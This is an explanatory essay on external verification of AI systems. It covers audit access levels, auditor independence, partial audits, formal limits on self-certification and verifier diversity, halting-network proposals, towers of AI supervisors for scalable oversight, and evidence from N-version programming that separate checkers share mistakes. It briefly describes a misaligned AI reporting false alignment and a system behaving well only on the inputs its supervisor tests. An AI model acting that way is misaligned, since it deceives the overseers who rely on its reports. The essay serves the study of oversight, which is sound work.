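# External Verification, Diverse Certifiers and Layered Partial Audits of AI

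## What it means to verify an AI system from outside

In external verification of AI, someone other than the company that built a system checks claims about the system or the company. For example, a developer might announce that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Customers, insurers and governments would want to know whether this is true, but they cannot tell from the announcement alone.

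Several parties could test whether an AI model can help a novice carry out dangerous biological work. The developer's own safety staff know the model best, but their employer wants to sell it. A government institute, private testing laboratory or university group has less stake in the result, but usually less information. A refusal from the public version shows little about what the model can do, because a safety filter may be blocking a model that could otherwise answer. A checker would want to test a variant with few safeguards to learn what the model can do, then the ordinary variant to learn whether the safeguards hold. They would want biologists who can tell a working protocol from one that only looks plausible. They would also want definitions of "novice" and "help", including whether help means more than a search engine provides, and evidence that the model tested is the one customers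 will use.

Much of this cannot go into a public report, because describing a test well would also reveal details of the danger. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for this reason. The public therefore has to rely on someone who has seen the withheld material, and most of the difficulty is in deciding who that should be and how much they may see.

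### Tests, audits and certificates

The auditee is the party being examined, usually the developer or a company that uses the system. The verifier is the person, institution or software that does the checking. An evaluation tests what a system can do or how it behaves, for example by scoring its answers to a few hundred virology questions. An audit compares the auditee's claims, systems or practices with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The virology score becomes audit evidence once someone sets the score at which the auditee's claim fails. The auditor may also examine things that tests can't measure, such as who in the company can overrule the safety team.

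Certification is a verifier's formal statement that something meets a standard. Accreditation is a higher body's statement that a verifier is fit to audit or certify. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how American food safety uses both. An auditor certifies a food supplier, and the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw that auditor's accreditation if investigators later link the supplier to an outbreak of illness. Brundage and colleagues treat the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of how badly self-certification, in which a developer certifies its own product, can go wrong under commercial pressure.

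People in the field use terms for assessing AI systems inconsistently. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk based on a review of what she puts at hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen (2025) complains that "auditing", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) are sometimes used as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. She worries that legislators can require an "audit" and companies can comply without making anyone safer. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) usefully distinguish between the capacities to assess a system, get access to it and verify claims about it, each of which has its own unsolved technical problems.

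Auditors also classify checks by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner or someone the partner hires examines them. For example, a police force buying facial recognition might test it for bias before paying. In a third-party audit, an independent body does the work, though Raji and colleagues deliberately call it "ostensibly" independent. A consultant paid by the auditee may count as a third party under this convention, even though the contract gives the auditee leverage over the result.

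### How much a verifier can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out a scale of access borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and read outputs. For the weapons claim, the verifier would type questions into the model and have a virologist grade the replies.

Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to words it did not output. An evaluator might then notice that the start of a refusal was only slightly more probable than the start of a real answer.

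White-box access lets the verifier inspect and modify the whole model, including its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour). The verifier can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new material, and see whether a dormant skill in biology appears.

The fourth kind, which the same paper calls outside-the-box access, includes source code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results. It is separate from the scale that covers the other three kinds. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so an evaluator could have all the model's weights and still not know whether the developer had removed the dangerous virology papers before training.

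*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have, because the evidence comes from the system under audit and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is not enough, because auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and outsiders cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Both views can be right. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

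Authors use these labels somewhat differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and other records, but not to the model's internals. It also names a typical investigator for each type: the model's owner for white-box, a business that deploys someone else's model for grey-box, and an external regulator or response team for black-box. The more independent investigators therefore tend to have less access, a tradeoff Bogen sees across the whole field.

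This trade-off depends partly on how access is set up, though. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly an employee's access, are another attempt to avoid the trade-off.

### Four ways of being separate

A verifier's independence has at least four parts, and a verifier can have some without the others. Organisational independence means that the auditee does not employ or direct the verifier. Financial independence means that the auditee neither chooses nor pays it. Informational independence means that the verifier does not have to rely on the auditee's word about what it is examining. Technical independence means that the verifier does not check the system with the same models, software or machines that the system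 depends on.

An auditor can be a separate organisation from the company it audits but have very little independence from it in money or information. HireVue, which sells software for algorithmic job interviews, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, a separate consulting firm. HireVue controlled the audit's scope and handled its publication, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit reviewed the company's documentation for only one of its candidate assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. They conclude that a third-party audit on such terms may work no differently from a first-party one.

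A state auditor with its own budget and legal powers might use an AI agent to read through a developer's records, with the agent running on the developer's own family of models. The auditor would be independent of the developer in organisation and funding. But a trick that fools the developer's system would quite possibly fool the agent too, and the developer, which supplies the records, could have altered them.

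*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to assess this sort of arrangement, grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. The first axis covers organisational and financial control of the auditor. Self-review gets the lowest grade, a separate organisation paid by the auditee gets a higher one, and an auditor appointed and paid by another party, with enforceable rights of access, gets the highest. The second axis covers shared technical components. The third covers evidence, graded by the strongest adversary whose tampering it could withstand. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so the imaginary state auditor, with a 3 for control and a 0 for components, gets a 0.

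This rule is severe, since an audit with one borrowed tool is surely worth more than no audit, but it stops an impressive ownership structure from making up for weaknesses elsewhere. A human can also provide the remedy by redoing the crucial check, because a human shares none of the AI's components, although people and machines may still fail on the same hard cases. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats access to proprietary information and financial independence as two separate design problems, which fits the HireVue case better than a single axis for control would.

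### A pass on a part

A partial audit is deliberately limited to certain claims, systems, activities or depths of access. Audits are normally partial. Raji and colleagues note that no auditor could examine an entire large online platform alone, and they think auditors should not want to, because "Does this advertising platform break the Fair Housing Act?" can be answered in a way that "Is there bias?" hardly can. Secrecy also narrows audits, since a company may show different auditors different parts of its operations so that none of them learns everything. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

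Partial audits do harm when people treat passing one as proof that the whole system is sound. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised its product as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing an accuracy test devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if that figure is correct, it is unrelated to how Clearview got its face data, which is what the lawsuits were about.

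This can happen even when nobody misrepresents the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. The vendors' scores were presumably correct, but according to Raji and colleagues, the institute therefore missed that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

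Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified object of study as if it were enough to judge the whole. In the weapons case, a developer's public product might pass a careful test while the developer's own staff, or a few favoured customers, use an untested version with fewer guardrails. Brundage and colleagues also borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing to describe the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees (no fraud) and the more modest job auditors have taken on. Part of their remedy is to give each audit an assurance level, which states how much confidence its conclusion warrants.

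Better evidence does not solve the problem by itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a small demonstration from a company that had been recording the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to set aside 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those the reading stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A digital fingerprint of such a reading is correct, and anyone can use it to confirm that no one has tampered with the reading, but it covers only the first part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that every important record should state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. Several partial audits might then be usefully combined, provided that someone compares these statements and that the auditors did not all leave out the same things.

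### From principles to audit systems

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop in April 2019, was an early systematic statement of the programme. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. The paper proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. It observed that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind it, not because of its publicity about safety. Its ten recommendations, four about institutions, three about software and three about hardware, ranged from bounties for finding bias to security features in chips. The first asked only for a task force to research how third-party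 auditing might work and who might fund it, which suggests there was little to build on. The paper also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified.

Two years later, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes from other industries to see what AI auditing could learn from them. Most were American, and they covered areas such as nursing homes, children's products, organic food and company accounts. For each scheme, they asked how it picks its targets, who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, who accredits the auditor, and what happens after the audit. Every scheme gave its auditors some access to confidential information, which outside critics of AI systems mostly lacked. Every scheme that let the auditee choose and pay a third-party auditor also required the auditor to be accredited. Raji and colleagues recommended an oversight board for AI auditors, a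 national incident reporting system and a register of audit results. They acknowledged that their evidence was selective and that they had examined the design features one at a time, although the features may well interact. For example, they suggested that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent.

That possibility is a good reason to look at whole arrangements, from a city ordinance to an international agreement, and to ask the same three questions about each: who is separated from whom and in what respect, how the verifiers differ from one another, and what each verifier can and cannot see.

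## The formal argument for external and diverse verifiers

Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, believes that mathematics can show why AI systems need outside checkers and why those checkers need to differ from one another. His 2026 papers on this are part of his research programme, Reflexive Reality, whose 93 core papers also cover the structure of physical law and the nature of consciousness. Five of them concern verification. Paper 30 is about systems that certify themselves, Paper 31 about groups of verifiers, Paper 32 about systems that upgrade themselves, Paper 40 about institutions and Paper 50 about the logic of combining certificates.

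The papers contain two different results. The first is that no program can correctly judge the behaviour of every program, itself included. This is true, and its core has been a standard theorem since 1953, but it gives no reason to prefer an external verifier. The second is that a group of verifiers can certify more than any one of its members only if the members can check different things. This is also true, and much easier to prove than Spivack makes it seem.

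### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone has written a safety checker, V. It reads the text of any program, always outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and is never wrong. A safe program here is one that never prints a recipe for nerve gas, whatever anyone types into it.

Take two very simple programs. Polite prints "hello" in reply to everything, so it is safe. Nasty prints the recipe in reply to everything, so it is unsafe. Now write another program, D, which works as follows:

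1. D obtains a copy of its own text. (This is easier than it sounds. Programs that print their own source code are an old programmers' trick.)
2. D runs V on that text and waits for the verdict.
3. If the verdict is "safe", D does whatever Nasty would do. If the verdict is "unsafe", D does whatever Polite would do.

If V returns "safe", D prints the recipe, so V is wrong. If V returns "unsafe", D only ever prints "hello", so V is wrong again. V must return one of these answers, so V cannot exist.

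Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give a more everyday version. A librarian keeps a catalogue that states, for every book, whether it will ever have a sequel. An author then announces that he will look up his own book and do the opposite of what the catalogue predicts.

The argument applies beyond nerve gas to any property that is both behavioural and nontrivial. This general result is Rice's theorem. A property is behavioural (or "extensional") if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a behavioural property, so the theorem does not cover it, and a program can easily check it by counting lines.

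Let φ_x be the function that program number x computes, which is undefined for inputs on which the program runs forever. Let P be a set containing some but not all such functions. Rice's theorem is that no program can decide, for every x, whether φ_x belongs to P.

Spivack proves a more abstract version for any class of procedures that meets two conditions, which Reflexive Reality's *Full Abstracts* calls "anti-decider closure" and the "fixed-point premise". Roughly, anti-decider closure means that anyone who has V can build the switch in step 3, which turns each verdict into the opposite behaviour. The fixed-point premise means that for any recipe F that turns one program into another, some program D behaves as F(D) does. This plays the same role as step 1 because it lets D respond to a verdict on itself. Spivack calls a system "diagonal-capable" when it is expressive enough to supply such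 fixed points, as ordinary programming languages are.

Spivack's popular account of the proof, *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* on Reflexive Reality, skips a step. It asks a certifier whether it will answer "no" to this very question. This shows that the certifier cannot predict its own answers, but it leaves out safety. Polite and Nasty connect the argument to safety, and they are also the reason the property has to be nontrivial.

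### What "every" leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but an auditor usually has to judge only one program, or one company's programs. For any single program, a correct checker trivially exists, because either a one-line program that prints "safe" or one that prints "unsafe" is right about it. The auditor has to find out which, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on how hard that will be in a given case.

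A verifier can also return "don't know" instead of a verdict. For example, a verifier could approve any program that contains no instruction for using the network and return "don't know" for all others. It would never approve a program that sends your files to a stranger, but it would also fail to approve many harmless programs. For some purposes, that is a good tradeoff.

Spivack draws broader conclusions than this allows. He infers that an AI system's report of its own alignment is no evidence of alignment. That may be good advice, because a misaligned system could produce the same report, but it doesn't depend on a theorem about all programs. The proof also doesn't prevent an AI system from proving a particular fact about its own code and giving that proof to someone who can check it. He also writes that the barrier gets tighter as systems become more capable, but a problem that no program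 can decide does not become more undecidable when the program being tested improves.

### Outsiders face the same limit

Spivack claims that the theorem constrains only internal self-certification and "does not constrain what external verification can achieve." This is wrong for any external verifier whose method a computer could carry out.

In step 2, D runs V, and this works the same way whether V came from the developer, a rival or a government institute. Melo and colleagues use a verifier that is a separate program from the model in their version of the proof, and they build an adversarial model that contains the verifier's code. Spivack himself applies the barrier to courts, scientific bodies and AI regulators in Reflexive Reality's *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge*, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the barrier doesn't affect external verification.

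Keeping its methods secret gives an outside verifier a practical advantage, but does not exempt it from the theorem. Somebody who wants to build D needs V's text, and a developer's own checker is presumably easier to get hold of than a regulator's. Secrecy therefore makes it less likely that someone will write D, or that training will produce something like it by chance. But D is a possible program whether or not anyone writes it, so V is still wrong about at least one program. Human judgement does not obviously help either. If human auditors follow no computable method, the theorem does not apply to them, but this would hardly show that they can do what no computer can.

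The case for outside verifiers therefore needs other grounds. There are good candidates, such as auditors being paid by the organizations they audit and colleagues sharing blind spots, but these are claims about people and companies that need empirical evidence.

### Systems that always stop

Alan Turing's halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever, and no program can do this correctly for every program. Melo and colleagues accept this but argue that nobody has to deploy an arbitrary program. Developers could build systems from parts with known guarantees, combined in ways that preserve those guarantees.

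Their main example is a feed-forward neural network, which passes numbers through a fixed series of layers and so always stops after a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker with enough time could run the network on all of them. The checker would pass each input and its output to a "judge", a function that returns true if the output is acceptable and false if it isn't. The checker would then know whether the network is aligned, meaning that the judge returns true for every input.

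An input of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, so there are about 10^301 possible inputs of that length. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking them one at a time is intractable, and they point to a more efficient method that works through the regions within which the network behaves linearly.

The fixed size of the input matters here at least as much as halting does. An earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), claims that if one can decide whether a system halts, its other behavioural properties are also decidable. This is false if inputs can be any length. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, prints the nerve gas recipe if T has finished by then, and otherwise prints "hello". This program always halts, but it prints the recipe for some n if and only if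 T eventually finishes, so anyone who could decide the safety of all such programs could also solve the halting problem.

Their more practical proposal is a filter that runs the judge on each output before release and substitutes a harmless output whenever the judge rejects it. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might occasionally produce 1.3. A simple function can clip every estimate to between 0 and 1, so nobody has to check every possible picture. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Recognising a working protocol for a pathogen among all the things a model might write is harder than clipping a number, and it is the task for which a developer needed biologists in the first place.

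Language models fit this picture fairly well, but agents built from them do not. A model might never produce the marker that ends its reply, so operators cut it off after a set number of steps. An agent, however, calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. A judge written for single replies also cannot assess the combined effect of a thousand replies. The 2024 version suggests an overall step counter, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces the system into a final state it cannot leave. It also suggests limiting the number of final states to about 32 (2^5), so that human specialists could examine each one. Melo and colleagues stress that a system that halts might still be misaligned. Halting only means that a finite search could determine whether it is.

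Even a question that can be answered in a finite number of steps may take too much computation to answer in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results of this kind, including that verifying simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, a standard component, is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. Großmann cautions that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The same caution applies to Rice's theorem.

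### Systems that change, and who supervises the supervisor

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, responds to Melo and colleagues. He grants that a checker can decide by exhaustive search whether any one fixed, finite system is safe. But he denies that this gives a guarantee across all finite systems, which he thinks is needed for a system that can rewrite itself.

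His main tool is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists") that hold in every finite structure. For any program, we can write a statement that describes a complete run, from start to halt, on a grid with time along one side and memory along the other. A finite grid that fits the description exists exactly when the program halts. A general method for deciding whether such statements hold in some finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

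This only partly answers Melo and colleagues. They want to verify particular systems designed to be verifiable, and a regulator who certifies one model doesn't need a theorem about every finite machine. Gumbau Mezquita's argument about computational difficulty is stronger, since he shows that checking even one fixed system can be intractable in the worst case. He gives the example of chess, which has a finite number of positions, about 10^44. A perfect answer therefore exists for each position, but no one can search them all.

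His argument about change concerns a rule Φ by which a system rewrites itself, so that program x becomes program Φ(x). He assumes that what a program turns into depends only on its behaviour, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. He also needs the technical assumption that a program that never gives any output is unsafe and stays unsafe when rewritten. Under these assumptions, some programs have the property that their next version is safe if and only if they are, and others lack it. Because this property is behavioural, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide it for every program. Spivack's Paper 32 similarly concludes that no total procedure inside a system can certify every change the system might make to itself.

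The theorem rules out a general method for approving every upgrade in advance, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular series of upgrades is harmless. For example, a program could replace itself each night with a version that prints the next whole number. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet anyone could prove that it would never print a negative number. This is a counterexample to the conclusion Gumbau Mezquita draws from the theorem, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

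For a system without such a proof, each new version needs a new check. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking takes time. If the new version starts work before the check is finished, it runs uncertified until then. The remedy is to make it wait, though developers in a hurry may object to the delay.

Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower of AI supervisors, with the system to be controlled at the bottom and each supervisor checking the level below. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only part of that system's behaviour and can miss violations in the rest. If a supervisor is strong enough to see everything, it is itself a general AI system and needs its own supervisor, so the system at the top is uncertified however tall the tower is. He thinks this problem applies to several well-known proposals for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help humans supervise AI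 systems more capable than either.

Melo and colleagues describe a similar regress for finite machines. Exhaustively checking one computer requires a much larger computer, which in turn requires an even larger one to check it.

Both halves of the dilemma have a gap. For the weak supervisor, the proof assumes that the supervisor judges the system only by its behavior on some finite set of inputs. It is then easy to construct a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on the others. But a verifier who can read the code can also reason about untested inputs. Anyone who reads "take the number and double it" knows that the result is even for every whole number, without trying any. The construction is therefore an argument against black-box access and a decent one for letting verifiers examine how the system works, and it applies to internal and external verifiers alike.

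Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the strong supervisor modifies itself, as the system below it does. He argues that a good supervisor must be able to run any computation, but he doesn't show that it has to keep changing. It could be a fixed program, and even a small one if the developer has to supply a proof of safety and the supervisor only checks it line by line. The regress would then stop at a program short enough for people to read. However, a proof that a modern AI model is safe may be impossibly hard to find.

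### What several verifiers can cover

Spivack's result about groups does not depend on any of this formalism. Paper 31 starts with a finite list of claims and a group of verifiers. For each claim, a verifier may give a verdict or abstain. Its coverage set is the set of claims on which it gives a verdict, and it is sound on its coverage if all those verdicts are correct.

A protocol then combines the verdicts into one group verdict. Spivack calls a protocol admissible if it does not "hallucinate", meaning that the group abstains whenever all its members abstain.

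Let K₁, …, Kₙ be the verifiers' coverage sets. If a claim lies outside all of these sets, every verifier abstains on it, so the group abstains too. The group can therefore cover at most the union K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ. If all the sets are identical, their union is K₁, and the group covers no more than one member could alone. So a group can cover more than any single member only if at least two members have different coverage sets.

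The group can reach this maximum by adopting any verdict that any member gives, since sound verifiers never contradict each other.

For an invented example, suppose that a regulator has 12 claims to check about a new AI model. Claims 1 to 4 are about what the model knows of dangerous biology, 5 and 6 about its safety filters, 7 to 9 about how well the developer protects the model's weights from thieves, and 10 to 12 about who in the company can overrule the safety team. The regulator can call on four verifiers:

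- A and B are testing laboratories that can check claims 1 to 6.
- C is a virologist who can check claims 2 and 3.
- D is a security firm that can check claims 5 to 9.

| Verifiers | Claims they can certify | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 6 |
| A and B | 1–6 | 6 |
| A and C | 1–6 | 6 |
| A and D | 1–9 | 9 |
| C and D | 2, 3 and 5–9 | 7 |
| A, B, C and D | 1–9 | 9 |

Hiring B as well as A adds nothing, as the theorem predicts. Hiring C adds nothing either, even though its coverage differs from A's, because A can already check everything that C can. Only D improves on A. Different coverage is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a new verifier has to cover something that the existing ones miss. None of the four can check claims 10 to 12, so even together they cannot verify who can overrule the safety team.

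Spivack sometimes states a stricter condition than his theorem needs. In Reflexive Reality's *Why Diversity Is Not Just Good*, he writes that only verifiers with "genuinely non-overlapping" coverage sets can bring an improvement. The abstract of Paper 31 requires only that the sets not be identical, and the example shows why that is the right condition. A and D together certify nine claims despite overlapping on claims 5 and 6, while C and D, which do not overlap, certify only seven. A regulator who took "non-overlapping" literally would choose the worse pair. Overlap also has a benefit that the model omits. Real verifiers can err on claims they cover, and A and D could catch each other's mistakes on claims 5 and 6.

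The need for diversity does not follow from the diagonal barrier, Spivack's name for the impossibility result, although he presents it as a consequence in the same essay. The proof is about unions of finite sets and would be just as valid if V existed. It also doesn't depend on who employs the verifiers. D could be the developer's own security team, and the group would still go from six claims to nine. The theorem therefore doesn't support the word "external" in Spivack's conclusion that improvement requires diverse external evaluators.

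The admissibility condition also rules out some valid inferences. Suppose one verifier certifies that a model passed its safety tests in June, and another certifies that nobody has changed the model since. Together these imply that the model now in use is the one that passed. If neither verifier can check this claim alone, both abstain on it, and an admissible protocol has to abstain as well. Spivack reasonably wants to exclude groups that make things up, but his condition also excludes groups that deduce new claims from what their members have certified. Much of the appeal of combining partial audits comes from inferences like this one, and a useful protocol would surely allow them.

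### How many kinds of verifier

Paper 40 turns the groups into institutions with roles, and gives a minimum number of roles. Suppose the claims are divided into k kinds and each role can check claims of only one kind. An institution then needs at least k roles to cover every claim, because each kind needs its own role.

This bound depends on the premise that each role checks only one kind of claim, though Spivack presents it as a measure of how much diversity good governance requires. The 12 claims above fall into four kinds (biology, filters, theft and internal authority), so under that premise they would require four roles. But laboratory A and security firm D don't fit the premise, because A can check both biology and filters and D can check both filters and theft. Adding one verifier who understood company governance would cover all four kinds with three verifiers. A sufficiently broad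 verifier could cover all 12 claims alone.

The bound is still useful to audit designers because it encourages them to list the kinds of claims that matter, name who will check each kind, and see which kinds have no one assigned. Whether one team can check two kinds then depends on the team.

Paper 40 also includes a theorem that rules out a "universal final judge". If the claims are nontrivial and the conditions for the diagonal argument hold, no institution can at once be total (it gives a verdict on every claim), sound (it never endorses a false claim) and complete (it never misses a true one). This is the same impossibility result as before, applied to an institution instead of V.

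Spivack takes the theorem to mean that a single global body for AI cannot be a final judge. But regulators and courts do not usually claim to be right about everything. A supreme court's decisions are final because nobody can appeal against them, even if a fair number are mistaken. The theorem would also still apply if the world had 30 AI regulators instead of one.

### Settling some claims completely

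The impossibility result has a positive counterpart, which Spivack calls stratified certification. A stratum is a class of claims that verifiers handle separately from the rest. If the claims in a stratum are too simple for anyone to build a program like D out of them, a verifier may be able to decide them all, even from inside the system. Spivack gives a very simple example in Paper 30, the claim that a number equals zero. A program can check this correctly for any number it receives.

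More useful strata are easy to imagine. Anyone with access can completely settle the claim "With its randomness switched off, this version of the model refuses each of these 500 requests" by making the 500 requests. The halting networks of Melo and colleagues, with inputs of fixed size, form a much larger stratum, although a complete check there would outlast the universe. In both cases, the claim is decidable because it is narrow. Its narrowness also limits how useful the answer is, since a model that refuses those 500 requests may agree to the next one.

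Paper 50 supplies a formal logic for this, with rules that mirror the ways a protocol can combine verifiers. Spivack proves that the rules permit exactly the certificates that some protocol can deliver. By "completeness" he means that the rules permit every certificate a protocol can deliver, but a group of verifiers may still be unable to certify many true claims. The last part of the paper shows that no extension of the logic can decide a nontrivial behavioural property for every program, because that would contradict the barrier in Paper 29, the general result that Paper 30 applies to self-certification.

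The same barrier applies to a group of verifiers treated as a single system. If each member follows a computable method, and so does the protocol that combines them, then the group is itself a program, so we can call it V and write D against it as before. This does not conflict with the diversity theorem, because that theorem concerns a finite list of claims, and a good team can cover all 12 items on a list of 12. But there are infinitely many programs to judge, and adding different verifiers can keep improving coverage without ever making it complete.

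### Producers, verifiers and adjudicators

The roles in Paper 40 differ in which claims they can check. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) instead divides roles within companies that use AI by what each does with a single claim. Evidence producers are the engineers, data scientists and product teams whose work generates logs and test results. Evidence verifiers, such as internal auditors, check that this evidence is genuine and supports what the producers say. Evidence adjudicators, such as a board of directors, decide how much evidence is enough and settle conflicts. This division is meant to prevent one party from controlling the evidence, the checking and the decision. Srivastava and Sah compare it to financial audit and to the "three lines of defence" in risk management, in which operating managers, a separate compliance function and internal audit each guard against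 the same failures.

In their rule, the adjudicator should take action D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D), where Conf(D | E) is the confidence, given evidence E, that the action is warranted, and τ(D) is a threshold the adjudicator fixes in advance. The threshold should be high for a decision on which lives depend and can be low for a small change to a website.

Spivack's model has no role for an adjudicator because its verifiers are always right when they answer, and so never disagree. Real audits produce disagreements and evidence that is only partly convincing, and someone has to decide what to do about them. A mechanical protocol could take a majority vote, but the regulator couldn't use it to decide how many confident biologists should outweigh one worried security expert.

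Srivastava and Sah also point out that coverage depends on the producers, which coverage sets obscure. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI system, with the same reported accuracy of 94%. One introduced it by a randomised rollout and recorded every case in which a doctor overruled it. The other let doctors use it as they pleased and kept only the accuracy figure. An auditor could check whether the system improved on what doctors did before at the first hospital, but not at the second, where the evidence was never collected and no longer can be. In the example of the 12 claims, security firm D can check claims 7 to 9 only if the developer has kept decent records of who accessed the weights.

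All three of these roles can sit inside one company, where the internal auditors, the engineers and the board have separate jobs and, ideally, separate loyalties, but the same employer. The scheme therefore separates functions without requiring organisational or financial independence. An outside verifier could take the middle role without changing the scheme's logic. Like Spivack's theorems, the scheme gives a reason to have different people do different things, but other arguments are needed to show that some of them should work outside the company.

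### What the computer has checked

Spivack publishes the five papers himself, on his website and on Zenodo, an open repository that does not referee deposits. Independent reviews of them are hard to find, but the work is recent and some may exist. The 2025 paper by Melo and colleagues appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*, while Gumbau Mezquita's is a preprint.

Spivack offers an unusual check on his proofs, which he has written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Authors can mark a gap in an unfinished proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts but flags. Reflexive Reality advertises a "zero-sorry" policy for the whole series, and the abstracts of Papers 30, 31 and 40 report no placeholders. But on the same page, Paper 39, on probability, reports three, and Paper 49, which treats the universe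 as an institution that audits itself, reports one.

If the code is as Spivack describes, there is little reason to doubt that the theorems follow from their premises. The mathematics is mostly familiar, and the new parts are short enough to check by hand. But Lean cannot check whether the premises describe any real system. When Spivack writes that separation of powers is "theorem-mandated", or that the theorems apply equally to courts, ecosystems and immune systems, he is interpreting the mathematics. In the Lean code, an institution is a collection of coverage sets with a rule for combining them. It has no budget, it cannot be lied to, and its verifiers are never wrong about anything they agree to judge.

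## Whether separate checkers make separate mistakes

Verifiers sometimes miss faults they are capable of finding, and the usual remedy is to hire another verifier. Suppose a testing laboratory misses one dangerous flaw in five. If a second laboratory is equally good and its misses are independent of the first's, both will miss only one flaw in 25, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A third such laboratory would reduce this to one in 125, and by adding more, a regulator could get as close to certainty as its budget allowed.

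This multiplication works only if the misses are statistically independent, meaning that the second laboratory is equally likely to miss a flaw whether or not the first missed it. Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have argued about this assumption since the 1980s and have produced much of the best evidence on it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority result. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) traces the method to 1978. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form with two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs' outputs differed by too much.

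Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were instructed not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every version.

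Knight and Leveson then ran the students' 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on just over 99% of inputs.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. The gap is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

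About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

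Organisational separation did not stop the students from making some of the same mistakes. Their two universities are about 3,000 miles apart, yet in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others.

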